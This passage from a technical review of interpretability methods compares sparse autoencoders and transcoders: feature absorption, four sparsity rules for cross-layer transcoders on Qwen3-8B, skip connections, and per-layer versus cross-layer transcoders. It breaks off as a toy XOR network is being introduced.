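Matryoshka SAEs still absorb some features. SAEBench measures absorption with two scores, which *AdaptiveK* (2025) explains. The first is the average share of the letter signal that comes from features other than the main ones. The second is the share of words on which the main features are inactive and a single other feature dominates. A Matryoshka SAE in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scored 0.22 and 0.25, with wide variation around both averages. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that the method reduces absorption substantially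 but doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs.

Bussmann and colleagues report slightly worse reconstruction and a modest increase in training time that depends on the number of nested dictionaries. In an attribution graph, worse reconstruction would give error nodes more influence. At a fixed L0, each general feature that stays active also leaves room for one fewer other feature. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the graph's purpose, but for comparing prompts, a slightly less complete graph with the shared node seems preferable.

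Another approach builds the hierarchy into the architecture. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports less absorption than in standard SAEs, and absorption that increases more slowly with width. It measures absorption as the part of the letter signal that no single feature explains, so the measure also includes ordinary splitting.

### Conflicting evidence from transcoders

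Shabalin and Piotrowski state that feature absorption, like splitting, does not appear in their transcoders by default. This conflicts with the derivation above. Their published measurements give only indirect evidence about whether a general feature fails to activate on specific cases, so they don't resolve the conflict.

Their finding that neurons rarely split is not enough, because an absorbing feature doesn't have to closely resemble the neuron, just as the "short" feature did not resemble the S direction.

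They also tested how well a neuron's activation predicts whether its matching feature fires. The median score was at least 0.977, where 1 means the neuron is always more active on tokens where the feature fires than on tokens where it doesn't. The score barely drops when a feature fails to fire on some tokens where its neuron is active, because both are inactive on nearly all tokens. If a neuron were strongly active on one token in 1,000 and its feature failed to fire on half of those, the score could still exceed 0.999.

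They also measure something they call "absorption", which they explicitly distinguish from absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it. It is the probability that a feature's closest neuron is among the 128 most active when the feature fires. This was 64% for one of their ordinary TopK transcoders and 63% for a public one, compared with about 1% by chance. Many features therefore fire mostly where a particular neuron is active, just as a specific feature fires mostly where a general one applies. The measurement doesn't show whether the neuron's main feature stays active on the same tokens.

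No single feature fired on every one of Ameisen and colleagues' "during" prompts, which suggests the opposite. But splitting would explain that result just as well as absorption does, so it is not a clear counterexample.

The derivation and the statement may both be right. Absorption requires the general feature's encoder to turn away from each specific case. Shabalin and Piotrowski's training left many features near their random starting directions, so it may have been too short for that to happen. With longer training or a different sparsity rule, the same architecture might absorb more.

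The first-letter test would be easy to adapt to transcoders, though it isn't clear that anyone has run it on one. The probe would have to detect the letter in the MLP's output instead of the residual stream. The researcher would also have to choose a layer whose MLP writes the letter, because a low absorption rate at any other layer would be meaningless.

Matryoshka training can help transcoders represent narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski used it on Qwen 3 4B and looked for features that detect common two-word phrases such as "social security". For 21.7% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the selected feature contained the phrase, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder. The test covered only narrow concepts, so it doesn't show whether the broad features had fewer gaps.

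## Four ways of enforcing sparsity on the same model

Training rewards a transcoder for using few features per token, which favours both feature splitting and absorption. The sparsity rule determines which features are active on each token, and therefore which can become nodes in an attribution graph. Zhuo and colleagues compared four rules by training a CLT with each on Qwen3-8B-Base. Every CLT had 32,768 features in each of 36 layers and was trained on the same amount of text with the same optimiser settings. All four had a target of 360 active features per token for the whole model, but two missed it.

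### How each rule chooses features

All four rules start from the features' preactivations.

**JumpReLU** learns a separate threshold for each feature, as *Gemma Scope* (2024) explains. A tiny change to a threshold usually doesn't change the output, so gradient descent gets no signal for adjusting it. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) solves this for SAEs with an artificial gradient that is nonzero only when a preactivation falls within a small window around the threshold.

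Nothing in JumpReLU itself fixes the number of active features, so the training loss needs a penalty. Ameisen and colleagues add up $\tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i)$ over all features. This function levels off at 1, so a very strong activation costs about as much as a fairly strong one, and the sum roughly counts the active features. Zhuo and colleagues instead penalise the distance from a target $T$, here 360:

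$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{T}\,(L_0 - T)^2 .$$

**Per-Layer TopK** ranks the features within each layer and keeps the ten highest, which makes 360 over 36 layers.

**Cross-Layer TopK** puts all 1.18 million features into one ranking for each token and keeps the top 360, wherever they are. It ranks them by the score

$$s_i^l = \max(z_i^l, 0)\cdot\big\|\big[w_i^{l\to l};\,\dots;\,w_i^{l\to L}\big]\big\|_2 ,$$

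where $z_i^l$ is the preactivation and the second factor is the length of all the feature's decoder directions joined into one vector. The score measures how much the feature would write to the model in total.

**Cross-Layer BatchTopK** also pools the tokens of a training batch. The budget averages 360 features per token, so difficult tokens can use more features than easy ones. A researcher tracing a single prompt has no batch, so after training this method needs a fixed threshold for every feature, much like JumpReLU.

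A made-up model with two layers of two features shows the difference. On the token "Paris", the scores are 2 and 1 in layer 1, and 6 and 5 in layer 2. On "the", they are 1.5 and 0.5 in layer 1, and 3 and 0.8 in layer 2. The target is two active features per token.

| Rule | Active on "Paris" | Active on "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Per-Layer TopK, one per layer | 2, 6 | 1.5, 3 |
| Cross-Layer TopK, two per token | 6, 5 | 3, 1.5 |
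| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, four per batch | 6, 5, 2 | 3 |
| JumpReLU, every threshold at 1.2 | 6, 5, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

With identical encoders, the graph for "Paris" has a layer-1 node under three of the rules and none under Cross-Layer TopK.

### The scores of the four CLTs

Zhuo and colleagues built attribution graphs for the same 100 prompts with each CLT. They chose prompts where Qwen predicts the correct next token without being too certain, and where that token is rare and doesn't appear in the prompt.

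| Rule | L0, whole model | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 3.0% (in training) | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK has the lowest error and the highest scores, with 20% fewer active features than JumpReLU. The replacement scores differ by up to 0.040 and the completeness scores by only 0.013. The wider range in replacement scores is expected, because replacement compounds errors along a path. If a tenth of every node's input came from error nodes, a path of four links would keep only $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ of its influence free of errors. The averages are reported without their spread over prompts or seeds, so the order of the three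 lower replacement scores may not be reliable.

JumpReLU overshot its target of 360 active features because the penalty for adding a feature shrinks near the target. One more active feature raises the penalty by about $4\lambda(L_0 - T)/T$, where $L_0$ is the number of active features and $T$ is the target. With the final $\lambda$ of 5, this is 20 when 720 features are active, about 5 at 452 and almost nothing just above 360. There, the improvement in reconstruction from another feature still outweighs the added penalty, so training settles above the target.

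BatchTopK undershot because of how Zhuo and colleagues set its thresholds. For each feature, they averaged the smallest activation that survived selection in each of 1,000 batches, leaving out batches in which the feature never fired. Suppose a rare feature fired in only three batches, with smallest surviving activations of 4, 5 and 6. Its threshold would be 5, so it would not fire on a token where its activation is 4.5, although BatchTopK might have kept that activation during training. The bias is worst for rare features, so a graph about an unusual topic could lose some of its most specific nodes. BatchTopK had the lowest FVU during training, 26.98%, but this rose to 29.04% when the thresholds replaced batch selection.

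JumpReLU ranks second on replacement score despite having the worst FVU. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its 452 active features, which offer more routes for influence than the 360 of the two fixed-budget rules. The definition of the score makes this plausible even if the extra features don't improve reconstruction. Suppose a later feature receives 3 from one transcoder feature and 1 from an error node, so the error supplies a quarter of its input. If two transcoder features supply 5 and −2 instead, they still total 3, but the score uses absolute values, so the error's share falls to an eighth.

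The number of active features is probably not the whole explanation. BatchTopK has fewer active features than Per-Layer TopK and a higher FVU, yet their replacement scores are nearly equal. BatchTopK and JumpReLU can also move features between layers, which Per-Layer TopK cannot, and this may have helped them too. A JumpReLU run that ended with 360 active features would help to separate the two effects. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) handles a similar problem by comparing reconstruction only among runs that ended with between 240 and 320 active features. Its JumpReLU SAEs had a target of 256 but, when noise disturbed their preactivations, ended as low as 122 or about 30% above the target.

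Earlier results on GPT-2 favoured JumpReLU, which gave the best tradeoff between replacement score and L0 but needed more tuning than TopK. These results come from *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by researchers from five organisations, who trained CLTs on 100 million tokens and scored graphs on 260 prompts. On Llama 3.2 1B, JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK performed about equally well. The researchers used the tanh penalty rather than a quadratic one. The language model, the amount of training and the penalty all differ from the Qwen study, so it would be premature to conclude that TopK is better in general.

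### Features that never fire

In the Qwen study, a feature counts as dead if it hasn't fired in the last 250 optimiser steps, or about 8.2 million tokens. Nearly half a million of the JumpReLU CLT's 1.18 million features were dead. Dead features can't become nodes, so this CLT in effect has a much smaller dictionary than the other three.

A feature that stays inactive contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its weights get no gradient from the reconstruction loss. Under JumpReLU, its threshold doesn't change either if its preactivations remain outside the window. Training therefore needs an extra loss to revive such features. For the TopK rules, Zhuo and colleagues train the dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. The usual loss for JumpReLU only raises the preactivations of inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this can keep features alive that contribute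 little to the computation, so having few dead features doesn't prove that the dictionary is good.

Dead features explain only part of JumpReLU's high error. Zhuo and colleagues' power law for width predicts that losing 41% of the features would raise FVU by about 9%, and their law for the number of active features predicts that using 452 instead of 360 would lower it by about 3%. Applying both changes to Cross-Layer TopK's FVU of 27.07% gives roughly 28.6%, well below JumpReLU's measured 32.17%. The laws come from Cross-Layer TopK and may not hold for JumpReLU, but the gap suggests that JumpReLU's surviving features were also worse at reconstruction.

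The training schedule affects how many features die. Zhuo and colleagues found that many died if L0 fell too fast, so they had to raise the penalty gradually and repeat the run with different coefficients. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tracked one run in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source library for training CLTs. They trained a JumpReLU CLT on GPT-2 with 24,576 features per layer and 209 million tokens, using the tanh penalty. As the penalty rose, L0 fell about a thousandfold and the number of dead features grew. Explained variance peaked early, then declined to 0.75 by the end of the run. The final L0 was 10.0, probably per layer.

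These curves don't show that the dead features caused the decline. A CLT limited to fewer features per token will reconstruct less even if every feature is alive, and in this run the CLT used fewer features per token as more features died. Either way, a penalty that makes graphs smaller can also permanently remove features from the dictionary, including some that would have been useful on other prompts.

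JumpReLU can leave fewer features dead. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data, reports few dead features after some tuning of the starting thresholds and other settings. Its training code also adjusts the penalty automatically to reach a chosen L0. Artificial data may be easier than the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model, but both of JumpReLU's failures on Qwen could come from the training settings rather than from JumpReLU itself.

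### Where each rule spends its budget

Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others. With ten features in every layer, Zhuo and colleagues measured an FVU of about 5% to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. It was around 25% in most of the late layers but under 4% in the last one.

Cross-Layer TopK activated more features in the layers that were harder to reconstruct. It activated 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, and only 0.90 in layer 36. Between layers 5 and 27, a layer's number of active features correlated at 0.85 with its FVU under Per-Layer TopK. JumpReLU had a similar pattern but varied more, from 1.35 features to 28.49, and also peaked in layer 16. BatchTopK followed the same pattern with fewer active features.

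The sparsity method considerably affects how many feature nodes a graph has in each layer. For a 20-token prompt, layer 16 has an average of 200 feature nodes with Per-Layer TopK, about 290 with Cross-Layer TopK and about 570 with JumpReLU. In layer 36, the final layer, Per-Layer TopK again has 200, while Cross-Layer TopK has 18. These counts don't measure how much Qwen computes in a layer, because features from earlier layers of a CLT help to reconstruct the final MLP's output. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude from the Per-Layer TopK graph that Qwen does a lot in its final layer, or from the Cross-Layer TopK graph that it does hardly anything there.

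Early layers received more features than their low error would suggest, for example 13.8 in layer 3. Zhuo and colleagues point out that early CLT features can write to all later layers with little extra overhead. Their ranking also favors these features at the start of training. All decoder weights begin in the same small range, but a layer-1 feature has 36 decoder directions and a layer-36 feature has only one. The layer-1 feature's joined decoder therefore starts about $\sqrt{36} = 6$ times as long, so the feature needs only a sixth of the preactivation to be selected. Training can change these lengths, and JumpReLU produced a similar profile without this ranking, so the initial advantage is at most part of the explanation.

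Cross-Layer TopK can move its budget between layers, and it reconstructed the first 27 layers better than Per-Layer TopK but the last nine worse. The largest gain was 2.0 percentage points of FVU, in layer 1, and the largest loss was 2.2, in layer 35. In layers 15 to 19 the gain was 1.3 to 1.6 points. Per-Layer TopK could therefore leave smaller error nodes in a circuit that depends on late features, such as those that favour a particular output word, despite its lower average scores.

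### More nodes or more error

Before pruning, the number of feature nodes is the number of active features per token times the prompt length in tokens. For a 20-token prompt, JumpReLU gives about 9,000 feature nodes, the two fixed-budget rules give 7,200, and BatchTopK gives about 5,800. Every graph also has 720 error nodes, one for each layer and token.

A smaller budget makes the graph easier to read but leaves more for the error nodes to account for. Zhuo and colleagues trained Cross-Layer TopK with $k$ between 5 and 20 active features per layer and found

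$$\text{FVU} \propto k^{-0.13}.$$

The first and last FVU values below are calculated from this law and the measured value for $k = 10$.

| Active features per layer | Per token | Feature nodes for 20 tokens | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 3,600 | about 29.6% |
| 10 | 360 | 7,200 | 27.1% |
| 20 | 720 | 14,400 | about 24.7% |

Halving the number of nodes raises FVU by only about 2.5 percentage points, while halving the error would take some 200 times as many active features, if the law holds that far. Adding active features is therefore a poor way to get rid of error nodes. Yet Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes were too common in many graphs for them to trace the important circuits.

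Pruning also makes graphs smaller, and it can select features by their influence on the output being studied. The sparsity rule can't depend on which output the researcher will study, so it must select features by how much they write. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues pruned one graph to 236 nodes with a completeness score of 0.87, to 55 nodes with 0.70, and to 27 nodes with 0.58. In these scores, everything that pruning removed counts as error.

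Lindsey and colleagues tested how much sparsity should come from training and how much from pruning. They trained ReLU CLTs on GPT-2 at several levels of sparsity and pruned the graphs by different amounts. For a given final size, the best replacement scores came from CLTs with about five to ten times as many active features as they wanted to keep. Relying on training alone gave worse scores, as did pruning a dense graph very heavily. By this estimate, a CLT with 360 active features per token suits a pruned graph with 36 to 72 per token. Repeating the test on a larger model would help show whether the ratio holds generally.

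### When the budget produces wrong features

A small budget makes the graph less complete. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that it can also make the features wrong. Their experiments use SAEs, but the mechanism doesn't depend on what the dictionary reconstructs.

Suppose a vector contains the direction $p$ whenever a text is about Paris, and in 80% of those cases also the direction $f$ for France. The two are perpendicular and have length 1. If the budget allows two features, a dictionary with one feature for each direction makes no error. Now suppose only one feature may fire and it is the Paris feature, with an activation of 1. If its decoder is $p + \beta f$, the expected squared error is

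$$0.8\,(1-\beta)^2 + 0.2\,\beta^2 .$$

The correct decoder has $\beta = 0$ and an error of 0.8, but the error is lowest, at 0.16, when $\beta = 0.8$. Training will therefore mix France into the Paris feature, since the two usually occur together. Absorption can also add a general direction to a specific feature's decoder, but in that case the reconstruction can remain exact. Here the mixture is an estimate of what the budget leaves out, and it is wrong in one case out of five.

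An attribution graph would show the wrong guess as an edge. On a text about Paris that doesn't involve France, a later feature that reads $f$ receives 0.8 from the Paris feature and −0.8 from the error node. These correctly sum to zero, but a researcher who looks only at features would see a connection that the model doesn't make.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of L0 on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them. With an L0 of 5, every SAE feature mixed true features together, especially those tracking the most frequent ones. This SAE still had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary made of the true features at the same L0. They also proved that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Features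 that rarely occur together also mix, with a negative sign. An L0 of 18 caused mixing too, but many features remained correct.

Nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the decoder directions overlap, using the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of features. Mixing increases this average because many decoder directions then share the same components. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers that use a few SAE features to detect known properties also performed best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may be too sparse.

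The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. On one Gemma layer, the overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using overlap more to rule out bad values than to find the best one. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. This could explain why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each feature, did better than BatchTopK in their SAEs at high L0. In the artificial data, JumpReLU tended to settle near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties. Forcing it to an exact L0, as the Qwen study tried to do, might remove one of its advantages.

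The ten features per layer in the Qwen study can't be compared directly with 200 in an SAE, partly because a CLT reconstructs most MLP outputs with features from several layers. Under Per-Layer TopK, up to 200 features can contribute to the output of layer 20, but only ten to the output of layer 1. If ten features per layer is too few, mixing may be worst in the early layers, although nobody seems to have measured decoder overlap in these CLTs.

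The schedule in the Qwen study at least avoided the risk of starting with too few active features. Zhuo and colleagues started their TopK rules with 3,600 active features per token and reduced this to 360 over the first quarter of training. In the artificial data, SAEs that started with too high an L0 still learned the correct features when it came down to the true value, but SAEs that started too low never fully recovered. Starting high doesn't help, however, if the final L0 is too low.

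Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that researchers shouldn't rank SAEs by their error at a given L0, because an SAE with the true features would have a higher error than one with mixed features. The replacement and completeness scores probably have the same weakness. A transcoder with the true features but too few of them active at once would leave large errors, and its graph would score lower than that of a transcoder with mixed features. So Cross-Layer TopK's lead of 0.04 over Per-Layer TopK could reflect better features, a better distribution over the layers or more effective mixing.

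A higher replacement score doesn't guarantee that the transcoders reproduce the model's predictions better. Lindsey and colleagues finetuned per-layer transcoders with skip connections on GPT-2 to keep the model's predictions closer to the original ones when the transcoders replaced all the MLPs. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Zhuo and colleagues report no intervention tests on their four CLTs and don't match features between them, so it is unknown whether a circuit traced with one CLT would show the same steps in another.

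## Adding a linear skip connection

A skip connection lowers a transcoder's reconstruction error without activating more features. It is a learned matrix that acts directly on the layer's input, so the transcoder's output becomes

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x .$$

Training adjusts the matrix together with the features, but the sparsity rule doesn't apply to the matrix. The matrix contributes on every token, yet it isn't counted in L0 and has no node in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues tested such skip transcoders on two language models and credit Paulo and co-authors with the earlier work on them.

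### Why the error falls at the same L0

If the matrix is all zeros, a skip transcoder is an ordinary transcoder, so the best skip transcoder at a given L0 can't be worse than the best ordinary one. The matrix also adds few parameters. In GPT-2 it has 768 × 768 weights, the same number as 384 features have, while the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) of Lindsey and colleagues had about 131,000 features in each layer.

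The improvement comes from a limit on what a few features can do. As long as the set $S$ of active features stays the same, a small change in the input changes an ordinary transcoder's output by the matrix

$$\sum_{i \in S} d_i\, e_i^{\top}$$

times that change. With 64 active features, this matrix has a rank of at most 64. The transcoder therefore ignores any change that is perpendicular to all 64 encoder directions, unless the change activates another feature. An MLP with thousands of neurons can respond to changes in nearly every direction of the stream. Adding $W_{\text{skip}}$ to the sum removes the limit on rank, but the added part is the same for every token.

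A single neuron shows how much this fixed part can capture. Suppose a neuron outputs $\text{ReLU}(u)$, where $u$ is normally distributed over the training text with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best straight-line fit is about $0.5u + 0.40$, which explains 73% of the variance in the neuron's output. If the neuron instead outputs $\text{ReLU}(u-2)$, it fires on about 2% of tokens, and the best line explains only 9%. The skip connection should therefore mostly replace neurons that are active on many tokens, while the features represent the more selective ones.

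*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's public dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, gives two reasons for using skip connections. First, MLPs seem to behave partly linearly. Second, a model may spread one feature over several layers, with a later MLP only passing it on or rotating it. The paper argues that a linear map represents this more faithfully than extra features would, and that it leaves the decoder free to represent what is new or nonlinear.

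The argument is convincing for layers where the MLP passes something on. An ordinary PLT would need a new feature at every such layer, and the graph would show a chain of near-copies. But a low error doesn't show that the MLP is doing this, because a line explains most of the output of the neuron in the example even though that neuron isn't linear.

The line can also introduce errors that the features have to correct. At $u = -2$ the neuron outputs zero, but the line gives −0.60, so the features would have to add 0.60 to bring the output back to zero. A node could then appear on a token where the neuron was inactive. Its label would describe the input correctly, but its edges would describe a correction to the linear map, not something the MLP wrote.

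### Edges that pass through an MLP without a node

Edges in an ordinary transcoder graph never pass through an MLP, but a skip connection opens a route through its linear part. On one token, leaving attention and normalisation aside, each layer now multiplies whatever is already in the stream by $I + W_{\text{skip}}$ instead of by the identity $I$. The edge from a feature at layer $l_s$ to one at layer $l_t$ becomes

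$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, e_t^{\top}\,(I + W_{\text{skip}}^{\,l_t-1})\cdots(I + W_{\text{skip}}^{\,l_s+1})\, d_s .$$

With one layer in between, the edge weight is $a_s e_t^{\top} d_s + a_s e_t^{\top} W_{\text{skip}}\, d_s$, where the first term is the ordinary edge and the second is the route through the MLP's linear part. With ten layers in between, the edge weight is the sum of 1,024 routes.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that a PLT with skip connections behaves like a CLT. Each feature gains "effective decoders" at later layers, which are its own decoder direction transformed by those layers' skip matrices. They hoped to get some of the advantages of a CLT using fewer resources. But the effective decoders are much less flexible than a CLT's because all features share one matrix per layer.

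An example with three features shows the effect on a graph. Feature A at layer 1 has activation 2 and decoder direction (1, 0). Feature T at layer 3 reads the direction (0, 1) on the same token, so it receives nothing from A through the residual stream. The MLP at layer 2 responds to A by writing (0, 4). An ordinary transcoder reconstructs three quarters of this with a feature B and leaves the rest to an error node. A skip transcoder might learn a matrix that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1.25), which gives an edge from A to T of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Feature B then has less of the MLP's output to reconstruct.

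| Into feature T | Ordinary transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Edge from A (layer 1) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Edge from B (layer 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Edge from the layer-2 error node | 1 | 0.5 |
| Error's share of the input | 25% | 12.5% |
| Share from layer-2 features | 75% | 25% |

If A gets all its input from a token embedding, B gets all its input from A, and T is the output being explained, the replacement score rises from 0.75 to 0.875 and the completeness score from 0.90 to 0.94. But B now accounts for only a quarter of the MLP's contribution to T. Most of that contribution has become a direct edge from A to T, which looks just like an edge through the residual stream, so a researcher could easily conclude that layer 2 contributed little to the result.

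This ambiguity affects a common kind of finding. When Gemma-2-2B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues see a path through "Texas" features and also shortcuts straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". In a graph from skip transcoders, such a shortcut could include linear contributions from every MLP along the way. The skip matrix applies to every token, so it is unlikely to store many facts about individual cities and more likely to capture broad effects, such as favouring place names. Researchers can check any edge by using $W_{\text{skip}}$ to calculate its residual and linear parts separately. Drawing these parts as two arrows would show that an MLP contributed, though not what it did.

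The scores also depend on how the software treats the linear term. If the software leaves the term in the error node, which holds the MLP output that no feature explains, instead of tracing it back to its sources, the error's share in the example rises from 12.5% to (2.5 + 0.5) / 4, or 75%, for the same transcoder and prompt.

Hanna and colleagues describe how the *circuit-tracer* library's backward pass stops gradients at the model's nonlinear parts and at earlier MLP outputs. Applied literally to a skip transcoder, this rule would cut the linear routes too. To keep them, the software has to let the gradient pass through $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ and hold only the rest of the MLP's output constant. The README of version 0.5.0 lists PLTs for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but Hanna and colleagues don't explain there or in the paper how the library treats a skip term.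 Readers would need to check the code before comparing scores from skip transcoders.

### Lower error with a worse score

Lindsey and colleagues trained PLTs with and without skip connections on GPT-2 and scored the unpruned graphs on 260 prompts. As expected, the skip versions had lower reconstruction error at the same L0, but their replacement scores were generally no better and often worse. The exception was at very low L0, where an ordinary transcoder has so few active features that the skip matrix contributes the most. At the same reconstruction error, the skip versions had lower replacement scores.

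Their explanation is that the linear map passes on errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction error is measured with the whole term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ included in the transcoder's output. But the input $x$ contains everything earlier layers wrote, including the parts that their transcoders failed to reconstruct. In the replacement score, only the part of the linear term that traces back to features and tokens counts in the transcoder's favor, and the rest counts as influence from error nodes.

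A change to the example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose layer 1 also has an error node, which supplies a fifth of B's input. With the ordinary transcoder, errors then account for 25% of T's input directly and 15% through B, so the replacement score is 0.60. With the skip transcoder, suppose the 2.5 from the linear map consists of 1.5 from A and 1 from the layer-1 error. Errors now account for 37.5% of T's input directly and 5% through B, so the replacement score falls to 0.575 even though the reconstruction error at layer 2 has halved.

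A feature's encoder responds to only one direction, so it is unaffected by any error perpendicular to it. A high-rank skip matrix responds to many directions, so it would plausibly pass on more of the error. Lindsey and colleagues believe this but report no experiment that isolates the effect. One could test it by splitting the error influence in the GPT-2 graphs into the part that runs through skip matrices and the part that does not.

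Results on Llama 3.2 1B were more favourable. The skip versions again had a lower replacement score at the same reconstruction error, but they reduced the error enough to do better overall. They still did not match CLTs. This fits poorly with the explanation that CLTs work well because MLPs are partly linear and the cross-layer decoders capture how features spread through those linear parts. If that were the reason, skip transcoders should do about as well, as Lindsey and colleagues note. Part of the gap could arise because all features share one matrix, and part from the errors that the matrix also carries.

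Skip connections helped more in another design that Lindsey and colleagues tried, the incremental CLT. Each feature has an encoder and a decoder in every layer, and its activity at a layer is the sum of its encoders' contributions up to that layer. Without a skip connection, this design performed about as well on GPT-2 as PLTs with the same number of parameters. Adding one made it perform as well as CLTs of that size, though the researchers had not worked out why. The value of a skip connection therefore seems to depend on the rest of the transcoder, so neither the GPT-2 result for PLTs nor the Llama result shows how much one helps in general.

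### The same prompt with and without the skip connection

McDougall and colleagues compared graphs of one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", in which the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B has to complete the abbreviation of an invented name. They built graphs with PLTs and CLTs, each with and without skip connections, then ranked the features by influence and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the circuit's total influence. CLTs needed fewer features than PLTs, and skip connections lowered the number for both. Skip connections also gave both types a lower FVU at the same L0.

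The smaller number of nodes, which they present as a benefit, makes the skip graph easier to read but doesn't show that it explains more. In the example without the layer-1 error, A and B each have an influence of 0.75 on the output in the ordinary graph, so each has half of the total feature influence. In the skip graph, A has 0.875 and B has 0.25, so A has 78% of the total. Influence looks more concentrated in the skip graph because much of layer 2's computation is no longer assigned to any node. Part of the improvement on the Gemma prompt could have the same cause, since the linear map carries influence that would otherwise go through intermediate features.

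The apparent conflict with the GPT-2 results may also come from a difference in measures. The replacement score falls when more influence starts at error nodes, whereas McDougall and colleagues count how many features account for the influence that comes from features. A skip connection could improve the count and lower the replacement score on the same prompt. One prompt is also very little evidence compared with 260 prompts, although the Llama results suggest that GPT-2 may not be typical of newer models.

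Nobody seems to have matched the nodes and edges of the two graphs. Doing so would show whether the features that remain after adding a skip connection keep their meaning, and which intermediate steps the linear map replaces. The comparison is feasible because McDougall and colleagues' public dictionaries include PLTs trained with and without skip connections at every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features and a target L0 of 10 or 100. A researcher could trace the same prompts with both sets and then calculate, for each feature missing from the skip graph, whether the linear part of the remaining edges makes up for its contribution.

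Some of the differences would come from retraining alone, so the comparison also needs two graphs whose transcoders differ only in their training seed. The release includes extra seeds for CLTs on the two smallest models, at one combination of width and L0. These could provide a baseline for CLTs with and without the skip connection. This baseline might underestimate the effect of the seed, because McDougall and colleagues initialised their CLTs from the features of trained single-layer transcoders rather than from random weights. In a related multi-layer dictionary that they initialised the same way, the decoder directions after training still had a fairly high cosine similarity with their starting values. If two CLTs started from the same single-layer features, their agreement would partly reflect that shared start.

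## Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on a model with a known circuit

A CLT's ability to write to many layers is useful when the model builds a feature over several layers, but it also lets the CLT skip steps that the model performs. These cases are hard to tell apart in a language model because its true steps are mostly unknown. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a CLT with a PLT on a tiny two-layer network whose weights they set by hand.

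### Chains of near-copies

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with both types of transcoder. The per-layer graph had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole path. The usual explanation for such chains is cross-layer superposition, in which several consecutive layers together strengthen the same feature, as if they were one large MLP. Shi and colleagues point out that every per-layer dictionary can learn its own copy of such a feature.

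Sharing features between layers predates the CLT. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, an SAE variant that covers several layers with one dictionary. According to *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), one of the crosscoder's original purposes was to resolve cross-layer superposition.

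Merging the copies makes a graph shorter and more robust. If the PLT at one layer hasn't learned the Copenhagen feature, the researcher can't trace the chain back past that layer. But merging also hides an interaction that appears in the PLT graph, where the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two groups then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the model really works this way.

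Lange and colleagues distinguish cross-layer superposition from a multi-step computation, in which one layer computes an intermediate feature and a later layer turns it into a different one. They suggest two tests: checking whether the intermediate result has its own direction, and preventing the later layer from receiving the earlier layer's output. If the layers only add to the same feature, the behaviour should remain in the second test.

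These two tests can disagree about a chain like Copenhagen's. Suppose the stream contains one unit of a feature and each layer adds half of the amount already there. Layer 1 adds 0.5 and layer 2 adds 0.75. No new direction appears, so this looks like a single feature. But layer 2 would add only 0.5 if it couldn't read layer 1's contribution, so the layers do depend on each other. Merging them would hide only the strengthening, which matters little for most purposes.

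The lengths of a feature's decoders don't settle the question either. *fmxcoders* reports that features in standard crosscoders have decoders of similar length across the layers, although only one or two layers on average drive each feature's activation, so a feature can write to many layers without representing something the model builds up across them. The measurement doesn't transfer directly to CLT features, which read a single layer.

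### A network that takes two steps

The toy network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true, and each input is either +1 (true) or −1 (false). The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

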